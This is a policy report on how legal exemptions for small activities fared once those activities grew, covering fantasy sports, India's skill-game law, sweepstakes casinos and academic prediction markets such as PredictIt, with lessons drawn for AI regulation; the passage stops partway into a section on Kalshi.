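# Regulatory exemptions granted to small activities that later grew, and what they imply for AI law

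## What a small-scale exemption is, and why lawmakers grant one

In 2006 the US Congress banned payments for illegal online gambling but exempted fantasy sports, and within ten years companies were running daily fantasy contests for cash across much of the country. In the early 1990s staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, wrote to the University of Iowa that they would not act against a small election market it ran for teaching and research. A later market that received a similar letter became a well-known place to bet on American politics. In 1996 Congress protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and that protection now covers platforms with billions of users.

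A small-scale exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that frees an activity from some or all regulation because lawmakers or regulators think it is small, new or non-commercial. Whether they expected the activity to stay small varies from case to case. AI law already has such exemptions for research, small developers and open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), so the record of older exemptions is useful.

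### The forms an exemption takes

Exemptions differ most in how, if at all, they are tied to the activity's original size. A descriptive exemption names a kind of activity, such as fantasy sports, without limiting its growth. A size threshold is a number of users, employees, dollars or units of computation below which a rule does not apply. The law professor Steven Bradford gives American examples in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). The Americans with Disabilities Act covers only employers with 15 or more workers, and at the time he wrote, a company could sell up to $1 million of securities without registering the offering if it met some other conditions. A hard cap is stricter because it limits the activity itself, for instance by setting a maximum stake per person.

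An immunity blocks lawsuits or penalties over certain conduct and may leave the rest of the business under ordinary law. Non-enforcement leaves the rule in place. A regulator's staff may grant no-action relief, which is a letter saying that they will not seek enforcement if the recipient meets stated conditions. The agency may also use enforcement discretion, declining to enforce a rule that it says applies. Sometimes lawmakers wait and pass no law. A research exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, which can change while the staff, equipment and data stay the same.

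An exemption can also be unstated. In a companion article, *The Cost of Regulatory Exemptions*, Bradford (2004) notes that a rule for "all green objects" exempts objects of every other colour without mentioning them. An AI statute whose duties begin at a certain amount of training computation likewise exempts every model trained with less.

### Reasons for going easy on small activities

*When Everything is Small* (Zale 2016), a study of home-sharing and ride-hailing, collects five reasons why regulators treat small activities leniently. First, one small actor adds very little to the problem. Second, enforcement against thousands of them costs a lot and recovers little. Third, a uniform rule burdens a small firm more than a large one, which strikes many people as unfair. Fourth, regulation can intrude on privacy. The federal ban on housing discrimination exempts landlords who live in their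 own building if it has no more than four units, because Congress was reluctant to regulate shared homes. Fifth, other pressures sometimes keep behaviour in check without regulation. States license day-care centres but not teenage babysitters, since parents usually know the babysitter's parents.

The babysitter case also shows that the reasons for an exemption have limits. Informal pressure works among people who know each other and expect to meet again, and Zale notes that it weakens as the number of actors rises and they become strangers. Privacy is also a weaker reason for an exemption once someone runs a business from their spare room.

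### Bradford's calculation

Bradford begins his economic argument by assuming that a rule does more good than harm when it applies to everyone. He then asks whether it would do still more good if it exempted the smallest firms.

Lawmakers exempt small activities because a rule's costs and benefits change differently with size. Part of the cost of complying is fixed. A firm has to find out what the rule requires, design a form and train its staff, which takes roughly the same effort whether it has five employees or five hundred. The rest of the cost rises with the amount of activity, and so does almost all of the benefit. The benefit of a minimum wage, for example, depends on how many workers it covers.

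Write F for the fixed cost, c for the compliance cost per unit of activity, b for the benefit per unit, and S for the size of the firm. Regulating the firm costs F + cS and yields bS. The cost is the larger of the two whenever

S < F / (b − c)

and a firm below that size should be exempt. (If b is no bigger than c, the rule is not worth having at any size.)

Suppose a safety rule for online services costs each service $100,000 a year plus $1 per user, and prevents $5 of harm per user. The rule's cost equals the harm it prevents at 100,000 / (5 − 1) = 25,000 users, so an exemption would cover services smaller than that. For a service with 10,000 users, the rule costs $110,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm, a net loss of $60,000 a year. For a service with 100,000 users, it costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm.

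The evidence that fixed costs matter is decent but messy. Bradford cites an estimate that federal regulation in 2000 cost firms with fewer than twenty employees $6,975 per employee, 60% more than it cost larger firms. Firms have a reason to overstate such figures when researchers ask them, and agencies have a reason to understate the cost of their own rules. Exemptions also complicate the comparison, because many of the small firms in the data faced a lighter rule or none. A 1986 study of pollution control found no substantial advantage for large firms and suggested that exemptions might be the reason.

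Richard Pierce, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1998 that small firms cause more than their share of the injuries, pollution and discrimination that regulation exists to prevent. Some evidence supports him. Zale mentions a study in which smaller firms appear to have backdated stock options more often than larger ones. Bradford replies that this justifies a lower size threshold for the exemption, but not abolishing it. However much harm a small firm does per unit of activity, the benefit of regulating it shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost stays the same. This reasoning is correct, but it shows only that some exemption is justified, perhaps for firms so small that nobody would lobby for them.

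More seriously, exemptions cost money too. Regulators have to draft the boundary and police it, firms have to work out which side of it they are on, and some will stay small or split up to remain exempt, which is known as bunching. An exemption is worthwhile only if the cost of regulating the exempt firms exceeds the benefit of regulating them plus these extra costs. If the extra costs are $20,000 per exempt firm in the example, the line drops from 25,000 users to 20,000. If they reach $100,000 per firm, no exemption is worthwhile.

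Bradford also rejects the popular argument that small firms need exemptions to survive, because an exemption can remove their reason to merge when merging would be better. Suppose five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that would produce benefits of 90 at each. If they stay separate, exempting them is best. But if they could merge at a cost of 50 into one firm that complies for 350, the rule would produce benefits of 450 for a total cost of 400, so the best outcome is for the rule to apply and the firms to merge. He grants that uniform rules raise barriers to entry and so weaken the competition that keeps prices down, which is probably the best case for exemptions to someone who cares little about small business for its own sake.

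### What growth does to the calculation

The model is a snapshot, and its answer can go wrong later in several ways. The plainest is that the firm grows. Let the exempt service with 10,000 users reach a million. The rule would now cost $1.1 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm, so each further year of exemption gives up $3.9 million. If the law set a threshold of 25,000 users, the exemption ended long before. If it only described the activity, the exemption continues, because the activity still fits the description. (Thresholds have a weakness of their own, threshold drift: a fixed number comes to cover different things as prices and technology move.)

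An activity can also grow without any single actor becoming large. Airbnb went from 50,000 listings in 2011 to 550,000 in 2014, and Uber passed a billion rides by the end of 2015, while the typical host still had one room to rent and the typical driver had one car. In the example, 1,000 services with 20,000 users each all fall below the threshold but together serve 20 million people.

The total alone does not refute the exemption. Applying the rule to all 1,000 services would cost $120 million and prevent $100 million of harm, so exempting them still saves a net $20 million. The total matters when another condition also holds, such as when the small actors share a chokepoint. If they all operate through one platform that can comply on their behalf, society pays the fixed cost once, and preventing the same $100 million of harm costs about $20.1 million in all. Zale's proposals rely on this.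 Airbnb and Uber already hold the records of who did what and where, which a city would struggle to gather host by host, and she wants regulators to treat the platforms as aggregators with duties of their own.

The other possibility is that small harms combine into something worse than their sum. A single short let has no visible effect on a city's rents, but thousands may take enough homes off the long-term market to raise rents. Zale calls the general difficulty the "one percent" problem, a term from the law professors Kevin Stack and Michael Vandenbergh. Each source contributes so little that exempting it seems harmless, and people tend to round very small shares down to zero. When such sources make up most of a problem, regulators can't solve it without regulating them.

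Finally, the harm per user can rise. If b in the example goes from $5 to $50, the line falls from 25,000 users to about 2,040. A service with 20,000 users was sensibly exempt before, but a rule that costs $120,000 would now prevent $1 million of harm there, even though the service has not grown.

Harm per user can rise because the product has become more powerful or because the activity has spread. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, help explain the second case by separating two things that lawyers mean by scale. In some cases "scale is more", and doubling the activity doubles the harm, or at least brings more of the same harm. In others "scale is different", and new kinds of effect appear past a certain point. Their clearest example is vaccination, where herd immunity appears only once enough people have had their injections. A hiring program that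 rejects people for an arbitrary reason is a nuisance if one employer uses it, since the applicant can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses it, it can shut that person out of a career.

They list four things that may change with scale: who the activity affects, what problems exist at all, whether the original weighing of costs and benefits still holds, and which remedies work. All four cause trouble for an exemption, because its drafters had seen only the small version of the activity. The hiring case is especially hard to handle with a threshold, because whether the lock-out problem exists depends on how many employers use the program in total. A ten-person firm that uses it contributes to the lock-out too, and a threshold based on firm size will miss that.

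In *Regulating at Scale*, Ohm (2018) argues that most laws treat a firm twice as large as at most twice as harmful, for example by multiplying a fixed penalty by the number of victims, even though a huge online platform's power grows faster than its user count. This supports heavier duties for the largest firms, but it has little bearing on exemptions for genuinely small ones.

Growth does not always strengthen the case for regulation. McKenna and Hartzog observe that once a behaviour becomes normal, people and technology may adapt to it and the harm per instance may fall. Compliance can also get cheaper when outside specialists spread the fixed cost over many clients, but this lowers the size at which a service should be regulated. If F is $20,000 instead of $100,000, the rule should cover services with more than 5,000 users.

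Lawmakers seldom know b in advance, and people who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about what to do in the meantime. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends restraint. It argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable, that early statutes bring biased enforcement and capture by the industries they govern, and that judges deciding one case at a time adapt better. McKenna and Hartzog reply, in effect, that by the time the effects are clear the technology may be too entrenched to change. They favour precaution, regular reassessment of the rules, and laws that take effect only above a given size. Much of the dispute is about which mistake is harder to undo, and that surely varies by activity. Both a bad licensing rule and an exemption backed by a billion-dollar industry can outlive their purpose.

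### How often exempt activities outgrow the exemption

This report covers fantasy sports, academic prediction markets, online platforms and crypto because they grew. These cases can show how each form of exemption worked after the activity grew, but not how often exempt activities grow. Treating them as a representative sample would make it seem that small-scale exemptions usually end in trouble.

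Most exempt activity probably stays small. An American workplace-safety rule exempts very small firms from some record-keeping. The exemption covers more than 79% of all firms, according to research that Zale cites, and hardly anyone writes about the firms that stayed small enough to keep it. A proper count would take every exemption that a legislature passed in some period and follow each one for about twenty years, including those for activities that shrank or vanished, but no such count seems to exist. Bradford complained in 2004 that exemptions had received "surprisingly little attention", and Peter Beck, in *Exemption Federalism*, still calls the ones for small producers "understudied and undertheorized". Beck adds that small producers exempt from national rules often remain under state or local ones, so their exemption may be only partial.

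The missing number, the odds that an exempt service grows large, can decide whether an unlimited exemption was a good idea. Suppose a law exempts 1,000 services with 10,000 users each. On the figures used above, this saves $60,000 a year per service, or $60 million in all. If some of them grow to a million users and stay exempt, the forgone benefit is $3.9 million a year for each. Sixteen such services, 1.6% of the total, are enough to cancel the whole saving. If they reach ten million users, two are enough. Growth on this scale is rare, but online markets are known for producing a few very large firms. A lawmaker who cannot estimate the odds can still avoid most of the risk by ending the exemption above a set size, so that services keep the saving only while they are small.

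## Exemptions defined by a description: fantasy sports and games of skill

The fantasy sports clause of 2006 exempted a kind of game by describing it. Companies later invented a quicker and far more lucrative game that arguably fit the description, so they could claim that Congress had already exempted it.

Fantasy sports began as informal gambling among friends. Each person picks an imaginary team of real athletes, and the team earns points from those athletes' statistics in their matches. In the 1980s baseball fans turned this into season-long "rotisserie leagues" with elaborate scoring. Daily fantasy sports contests last a day or a week, and strangers play them online for cash.

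### The conditions in the American clause

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting money for unlawful internet bets, and it requires banks and card companies to identify and block such payments. The Act defines a bet broadly but excludes fantasy games that meet a short list of conditions. The Congressional Research Service's February 2016 report, *Daily Fantasy Sports*, is a good guide to these conditions.

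A fantasy team cannot copy the current membership of a real one. Without this rule, someone could bet on the New York Yankees by entering their roster as a "fantasy team." Daily sites comply easily by putting a price on every athlete and giving each entrant an imaginary budget, the salary cap, for assembling a mixed team.

The organiser has to fix and announce the prizes in advance, and their value cannot depend on how many people enter or what they pay. An ordinary office pool, in which the winner takes whatever everyone put in, arguably fails this test. A company with some capital can pass it by guaranteeing the prize. Suppose a site offers 100 places at $10 each and promises $900 in prizes. If the contest fills, the site collects $1,000 and keeps $100, a commission of 10% (the usual range was 5% to 15%). If only 80 people enter, it collects $800, still pays out $900 and loses $100. The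 contest meets the condition because the prize is $900 either way, even though the company set that figure by subtracting its commission from the fees for a full contest.

For the exemption to apply, the Act requires results to reflect the participants' relative knowledge and skill and to come predominantly from athletes' accumulated statistics in multiple real events. Two games on the same evening count as multiple events. The Act does not specify how much chance may remain. There is decent evidence that skill affects results. A study in *Sports Business Journal* found that 1.3% of players took 91% of all players' profits in the first half of the 2015 baseball season. In a survey that summer, 70% of participants had lost money.

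Finally, no result may rest on the score, the point spread or the performance of real teams, or solely on one athlete's performance in one event. This excludes ordinary sports bets. A daily fantasy team with a full roster easily meets the condition, but the word "solely" also leaves room for contests much closer to a bet. Companies such as PrizePicks and Underdog later sold "pick'em" contests, in which the customer predicts whether two or more athletes will beat or miss listed figures. On the companies' reading, these contests meet the condition because they involve more than one athlete. They work in much the same way as a bookmaker's parlay, which pays only if several predictions all come true. New York's gaming regulator banned such contests in 2023.

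All of these conditions concern the type of game. The clause has no limit on entry fees, prizes or the length of a contest, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had already set a size threshold in an earlier gambling law. The Illegal Gambling Business Act of 1970 applies only where five or more people run the business and it has either operated for more than 30 days or taken in $2,000 in a single day.

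### How the clause got into the Act

In 1998 the Senate passed a ban on internet gambling, sponsored by Jon Kyl of Arizona, that also exempted fantasy sports, but it never became law. The account of what happened in 2006 comes mostly from The Hill's *How the daily fantasy sports industry was born*, a 2015 newspaper article based on interviews with people who were involved.

Major League Baseball raised the idea of a fantasy sports exemption with the other professional leagues, and lobbied for it after none of them objected. The National Football League, perhaps the strongest supporter of the gambling ban, accepted the exemption but hadn't asked for it. The sponsors had attached the ban to an unrelated bill at the last stage, when a single lawmaker could have sunk it, so nobody wanted a fight over a side issue. James Leach, the Iowa Republican who sponsored the ban in the House, remembered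 the exemption as "one of these de minimis issues", a lawyer's term for something too small to bother with. He recalled colleagues shaking their heads and saying that it was trivial, but that objecting would reopen the whole bill. He was emphatic that "no one had ever conceived of" daily contests.

These recollections were given nine years later, some of them anonymously. By then several leagues also owned stakes in the daily fantasy companies, which gave them a reason to deny any foresight. But the dates support the recollections, since FanDuel, the first of the two big companies, started in 2009 and DraftKings in 2012.

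Leach's account suggests that lawmakers assumed fantasy sports were slow and harmless, decided by "the outcome at the end of the year". They need not have thought that few people played. By 2015 the industry's trade association put the number of season-long players at nearly 60 million, about forty times the number of paying daily players a year earlier. A cap on participants would therefore have hit the older, milder season-long game first. The features that changed were the pace, the stakes and the presence of a company taking a cut of every contest, and the clause limited none of them.

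### Growth, and what the clause did not do

FanDuel and DraftKings together had fewer than 20,000 paying users in 2011 and 1.4 million in 2014. Revenue grew more slowly. The whole daily fantasy sector kept about $86 million in 2014 after paying prizes, or roughly $60 per paying user, while legal gambling in the United States, including casinos and lotteries, kept nearly $70 billion. Investors expected growth, and in 2015 they valued each company at more than $1 billion. Neither made a profit, because both spent so heavily on advertising.

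User counts are a poor measure of daily fantasy sports after 2018, when the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. DraftKings and FanDuel then used their customer lists and brands to become bookmakers. DraftKings reported revenue of about $4.8 billion for 2024, most of it from sports betting and online casino games.

The 2006 clause did not make daily fantasy sports legal, though many people believed it did and some still do. It excludes qualifying games from the Act's definition of "bet", which exempts them only from the Act's own payment rules. Under another provision, nothing in the Act alters any federal or state law prohibiting, permitting or regulating gambling. A federal appeals court wrote in 2009 that the Act "itself does not make any gambling activity illegal", and it makes none legal either. A contest could meet every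 condition in the clause and still be a crime in the state where the player was. It could even be a federal crime, because the 1970 statute punishes gambling businesses that break state law.

For a few years this hardly mattered, because few states had laws on fantasy sports. In most states, legality depended on whether skill or chance decided the result. Two state legislatures considered daily fantasy sports in 2014, and at least a dozen did in 2015. In October 2015, Nevada decided that operators needed a gambling licence. Attorneys general in New York, Illinois, Texas and several other states concluded that the contests were illegal gambling, while those in Massachusetts and Rhode Island concluded that state law allowed them and wanted consumer rules added.

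New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, ordered both companies in November 2015 to stop taking bets in the state. In his letter to FanDuel, he drew the distinction that Congress had left out. He argued that people in traditional leagues drafted teams together, managed them all season and played for bragging rights or side bets, while the host site made its money from fees and advertising. FanDuel, he said, set the prizes and the athletes' "salaries", profited directly from the wagering and sold a game "designed for instant gratification". A judge granted injunctions against both companies on December 11, and an appeals court suspended the injunctions the same day.

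Maryland had already made the same mistake as Congress in 2012, when its legislature exempted "fantasy competition" from its gambling laws. In January 2016 its attorney general advised that it was unclear whether the exemption covered daily contests. Vantiv, which processed many of the two companies' payments, announced that it would stop handling daily fantasy transactions at the end of February 2016, and Citigroup said it would block those of New York residents until the courts decided. The federal clause granted only a payments exemption, which was of little use once enough state officials called the underlying game illegal.

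State legislatures then began to allow the contests. Virginia passed a licensing law in March 2016, and New York followed in August with a statute that classed the contests as games of skill and taxed them. New York's highest court upheld the statute by four votes to three in 2022. Many other states passed similar laws.

### Changing the law as part of the business plan

The two companies practised what the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call "regulatory entrepreneurship", in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) includes DraftKings among its examples, along with Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. Such a company launches in a legal grey area, tries to become "too big to ban" before officials act, and then asks its customers to lobby for it. Pollman and Barry think this works best for well-funded start-ups with a popular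 product that can grow fast, especially when the obstacle is state or local law and the company can fight in politics instead of in court.

An exemption that only describes an activity suits this strategy well. A start-up in a legal grey area has to persuade investors, banks and advertisers that it is probably lawful, and a federal clause containing the words "fantasy sports" helps to persuade them, even if it has no bearing on state law. A company that may have to close next year also has more reason to advertise heavily if a large and enthusiastic customer base would keep it open. Five states accounted for roughly 40% of the daily fantasy sports sector's usage and revenue, which helped the companies see where lobbying would be most useful.

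The companies have a fair case. They asked for licensing laws in public, and legislators who voted for those laws could see the product and its customers. If Congress had refused to exempt fantasy sports, it would have blocked a product that did not yet exist, but tens of millions of season-long players would have had trouble paying their league fees by card. In the meantime, though, customers were at risk. In 2016 it was unclear what would happen to their account balances if an operator went bankrupt, and nobody enforced an age limit in states without regulation.

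### India's skill exception

The same thing happened in India over a longer period, and much more money was eventually at stake. The Public Gambling Act of 1867, a colonial statute against "common gaming houses", excluded games of "mere skill", and many state laws later included similar exceptions. The exception did not limit the stakes or the number of players.

The courts decided which games qualified, and Supreme Court Observer's *Prohibition of Gambling* traces the rulings. In 1957 the Supreme Court separated competitions of skill from gambling, and in 1968 it held that rummy is predominantly a game of skill. A High Court ruled in 2017 that Dream11, the largest Indian fantasy sports company, offered a game of skill. The Bombay High Court agreed in 2019, reasoning that success depended on the user's knowledge, judgment and attention and not on the result of any particular match. But in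 2012 the Madras High Court had held that rummy becomes gambling when people play it for stakes. That case reached the Supreme Court, which let the parties withdraw it in 2015 without deciding the point.

In 2021, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka amended their laws to remove the exemption for skill games played online for money. The Madras and Karnataka High Courts struck down the amendments. They held that the states' constitutional power over "betting and gambling" covered only games of chance, and that the companies had a constitutional right to run skill games as a business. Under these rulings, an exemption that colonial lawmakers had chosen as a matter of policy became a constitutional limit, which the states could not remove by amending their laws.

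The market grew large under this protection. According to the Press Information Bureau's *A New Era of Online Gaming Governance* (2026), a government briefing, Indian online gaming generated 232 billion rupees (around $2.8 billion) in 2024, 77% of it from games in which players pay per transaction. The briefing also estimates that online money games had affected about 450 million people, with losses above 200 billion rupees. This estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the government that banned the games and is given without a method or period. It works out to about 450 rupees (around $5) per person, so if the total is right, the serious harm must have fallen on a much smaller group.

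In August 2025, India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which bans online games played for money, whether they depend on skill, chance or both. Anyone who offers one faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees. Advertising one carries up to two years in prison, and banks may not process payments for these games. The ban took effect on May 1, 2026.

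Later that month the Supreme Court reversed the two High Courts in *State of Tamil Nadu v. Junglee Games*, which SCC Online's *Betting on games of skill is gambling, not business* (2026) describes in full. The Court held that an activity is betting if it involves a stake, an uncertain outcome, and the hope of winning substantially more than the stake. Whether the game needs skill is irrelevant, because even an expert does not know in advance who will win. The judges treated the 1867 exclusion as a policy choice from a different technological era, and observed that every mobile phone can now become a virtual gambling house. As Shrivastava (2026) reports in *No Constitutional Protection For Betting On Games Of Skill*, betting on skill games has protection only where a legislature chooses to create an exception, so lawmakers can keep the exemption or drop it. In October the Court dismissed requests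 to review the judgment, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*.

The Court left room for tournaments that charge an entry fee, reasoning that the fee buys the right to take part and is not a stake. In *From Skill to Stakes*, published by Supreme Court Observer, the Indian legal academics Sudhanshu Kumar and Harsha N write that a chess tournament with a fixed registration fee and a predetermined prize might not count as betting, while a rummy site whose prizes come entirely from players' pooled money does. They criticize the judgment for not clearly separating the two. The American clause of 2006 relied on much the same distinction. It required prizes that do not vary with entries or fees, and daily fantasy companies met this requirement by guaranteeing the prize and limiting the number of places.

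In a companion case, *Directorate General of Goods and Services Tax Intelligence v. Gameskraft Technologies* (2026), the Court looked past the form of the payment. It treated the money that fantasy players pay into a shared prize pool as a stake and upheld a 28% tax on it. The companies had been paying 18% on their commission. If a player deposits 100 rupees and the site keeps 10, the tax rises from 1.8 rupees to 28, nearly three times what the site earns. Tax officers had originally demanded even more by counting every stake, including winnings that players staked again. If a player deposited 100 rupees and kept playing until the stakes added up to 400, the tax would have been 112 rupees. *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that after the ruling, officers recalculated the tax on deposits and cut their demands on Dream11 and two other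 large companies by 75%.

The national ban is still under challenge, and in August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to a final hearing, as Telangana Today reported in *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act*. The companies can no longer get far by arguing that they have a right to offer betting, but they have another argument, based on the ruling that defeated them. In *Junglee Games*, the Court insisted that betting and gambling are matters for the states, which makes it less obvious that the national parliament had the power to ban them.

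### Sweepstakes casinos

American law also has an old, largely unwritten allowance for promotional prize draws. Most states treat an activity as gambling when it combines a prize, chance and payment, so a soft-drink company may give away a car at random as long as people can enter without buying a drink. Sweepstakes casinos made the prize draw itself the product. Customers buy play coins that have no cash value and receive bonus coins of a second kind, which can win real money on slot-machine games. Anyone can also get some of the second kind free, for instance by writing in, so the companies argue that nobody pays to gamble. The free-entry rule made sense when prize draws existed to sell something else, but it did not require that they do so. States reacted faster than they had to daily fantasy. In 2025 Montana, Connecticut, New Jersey, California and New York passed laws banning these casinos,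 and in California tribes that run ordinary casinos backed the ban.

### Licensing, prohibition and tolerance

The wording of an exemption does not seem to settle how it ends. The American clause and the Indian exception both favoured games of skill without limiting their size, yet the first led mostly to licences and the second to prison terms. Politics probably explains more. Daily fantasy companies had sports leagues and television networks as investors, and they could stay out of hostile states while they won support in friendlier ones. India's companies relied on the courts, the opposite of the approach that Pollman and Barry found most promising. Bar and Bench's *All in* describes them as going "all in" on the argument that games of skill are not gambling. That argument protected them for years, until the national parliament closed the whole market with one Act.

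Licensing kept the product available and added the missing consumer rules, but it was hard on small operators. Virginia's 2016 law charged a registration fee of $50,000. FanDuel and DraftKings had about 95% of the sector's revenue in 2014, which left roughly two dozen smaller companies to share some $4 million, an average of about $180,000 each. Virginia's fee alone would have taken more than a quarter of that. This is the fixed cost in Bradford's calculation, and it fell on firms that had stayed small, although the growth of two others had made the rule necessary. A fee that rose with revenue would have avoided the problem.

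California is the main example of tolerance. Its Assembly approved a bill to license daily fantasy in January 2016, but the bill never became law, and the companies kept operating. In July 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta issued an opinion that daily fantasy contests are illegal under state law. The governor disagreed, and the big operators kept taking entries. Customers there can play but lack the protections of a licensing law, and companies can't be sure they may keep their revenue. This looks like the worst of the three outcomes for nearly everyone except a company that expects to lose the vote.

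Prohibition is the cleanest option on paper, but India's 2025 Act also contains new exemptions for e-sports and "online social games", and these again describe kinds of game. The regulator can at least rule on a particular game by examining whether players pay stakes, whether they expect to win money and whether they can sell what they win outside the game. It will need to make such rulings, since one petition before the Supreme Court in August already asked for action against platforms that allegedly offer gambling in the guise of social games and e-sports.

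## An exemption with hard caps: academic prediction markets

Staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) let universities run small betting markets, but capped the number of traders and the amount each could stake. Congress later left such limits out of the fantasy sports clause. The exempt markets stayed small, but the wider industry grew because companies could register with the CFTC as exchanges and offer a similar product without caps.

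### Event contracts and the Iowa letters

Traders in these markets buy and sell event contracts, which usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. GlobeNewswire's *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014) reported that on the morning the site PredictIt opened, a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 Democratic nomination cost 74 cents on a test version of the site, which implies a chance of about 74%. She won the nomination, so someone who bought a contract at that price and held it would have made 26 cents before fees.

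The first such market to get relief was at the University of Iowa, where professors wanted to know whether trading could predict elections better than opinion polls. Their early markets had about 200 traders each. For the 1992 presidential race they planned to admit people from around 20 universities, and they asked whether federal commodities law would apply. CFTC staff replied that year, saying only that they would not recommend enforcement, given that fewer than 1,000 people would trade, nobody could invest more than $500, and the professors would take no pay and do no advertising. Most traders put in $25 or less. The relief did not excuse breaches of state law, and the staff asked Iowa to report any change in how the market worked.

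A second letter, in 1993, extended the relief to contracts on economic indicators and some exchange rates. It allowed up to 2,000 traders in a market but kept the $500 limit. According to the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), the staff granted this without asserting jurisdiction, which left open whether federal law covered betting on elections. From 2005, many others asked the agency how the law applied to them. The CFTC sought public comment on the question in 2008, received 31 replies and took no further action.

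### PredictIt's caps

Victoria University of Wellington (2014), in New Zealand, asked for similar relief with higher limits. It argued that tight caps hurt the research because one person can distort the price when few people trade, and because people who sign up and never trade use up places. It expected no more than a few thousand people to trade on any election except a presidential one. In 2008, a group of 22 academics, including two of the Iowa market's founders, had proposed a limit of $2,000 a year per person and no limit on the number of traders.

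CFTC staff (2014) agreed that October, in Letter 14-130. PredictIt had to be small-scale, not-for-profit and for academic purposes. Each contract could have at most 5,000 traders, who could each invest no more than $850 in it. University staff had to oversee the market without extra pay, fees could only cover costs, and any advertising had to disclose that the market was unregulated and experimental. An outside company, Aristotle, would check customers' ages and identities.

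The $850 cap is Iowa's $500 cap adjusted for inflation since 1992, which gives $844.99, rounded to $850. Together the two caps limited the total investment in a contract to 5,000 × $850 = $4.25 million, compared with $1 million in Iowa's largest markets. A trader who spent the full $850 on Clinton contracts at 74 cents could have made a profit of about $300.

The staff used these caps to distinguish PredictIt from Nadex, a commercial exchange that the CFTC had barred from listing election contracts in 2012. They explained that PredictIt's "very low" caps meant it could not threaten the integrity of elections in the same way. Small scale was therefore an explicit condition of this exemption, but at most an assumption behind the fantasy sports clause. The letter did not cap the number of political contracts, however, so PredictIt could still grow by listing more questions.

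### The withdrawal and *Clarke v. CFTC*

In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. The notice from the CFTC (2022) lists nine conditions and states that the university had not complied, without saying which condition it had broken or how. The staff wanted all remaining contracts closed by February 15, 2023.

Traders, academics and Aristotle sued in *Clarke v. CFTC*, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the market open while it considered their appeal. In March 2023 the staff withdrew their notice and sent a new letter, this time giving reasons. According to *CFTC’s PredictIt Claims Focus on Relationship Between Aristotle and New Zealand University*, they pointed to statements by Aristotle's lawyers in court, which suggested that PredictIt had been a joint venture from the beginning. If so, it had never met the conditions. The university's lawyers, Nightingale and Barker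 (2023), replied to the letter in April in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*.

In July the Fifth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the traders. It held that they could challenge the withdrawal even though the letter was only a promise by staff, and that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because the staff had originally given no reasons for it. The court ordered an injunction while the case went on, and PredictIt stayed open.

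After *Clarke*, at least in that circuit, agency staff must explain why they are revoking a no-action letter that people have come to depend on, even if they reserved the right to end it at their discretion, as they did in Letter 14-130. Vague conditions also made revocation harder. Limits on traders and dollars are easy to check, but it is arguable whether a university project still counts as academic and not-for-profit when a company helps to run it.

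In July 2025 CFTC staff removed the limit of 5,000 traders and replaced the $850 limit with the federal limit on individual campaign contributions, which was then $3,500 and rises with inflation. They also let the university hand the market to a US non-profit that may hire for-profit companies, including Aristotle, to run it day to day. This is close to the arrangement they had objected to in 2023.

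The market's lawyers gave the staff a good reason to drop the trader cap. They said that popular contracts had filled up, so new traders could not join and prices became unreliable. If so, the cap was spoiling the data that the exemption existed to produce. Inflation was one reason for the higher investment limit, but it explains only a small part of the increase, since $850 in 2014 was worth about $1,150 in 2025. The staff wrote that the investment limit would keep the market small, but a limit per person mainly restricts how much each trader can lose. If 100,000 traders each invested the maximum, one contract would hold $350 million, about 80 times the old maximum.

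### How an exchange lists a contract without approval

By 2025 the caps mattered little to the industry, because most of it was using a procedure that lets exchanges certify their own contracts. Until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. The agency took this to require an economic purpose, such as hedging (protecting a business against a change in prices). Congress abolished both requirements that year and introduced self-certification. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, explains how this works.

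A company first registers as a designated contract market, the type of exchange that may sell derivatives to the general public. Its duties include monitoring trading, enforcing its own rules and avoiding contracts that are easy to manipulate. To list a contract, the exchange writes the terms, certifies that they comply with the law and sends the certificate to the CFTC at least one business day before trading starts, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

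The CFTC can pause a contract while it pursues the exchange for a false certification. Under a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it can also ban an event contract that involves illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or "gaming", if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. To do so, it opens a 90-day review, asks the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, and then issues a decision. An academic market needed the staff's permission and had to accept their caps, whereas a registered exchange has no caps and can keep offering a contract unless the CFTC acts to stop it.

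Congress foresaw sports contracts when it passed the 2010 provision. Senator Blanche Lincoln, its author, said on the Senate floor that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose and that people would use them "solely for gambling". The provision allows the CFTC to ban such contracts but does not require it to. In 2026 Lincoln wrote to the agency that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because of its effects on advertising, clothing sales and hospitality.

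### Kalshi's move into sports

Kalshi opened as a registered exchange in 2021. Across all registered exchanges, the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) counts an average of five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

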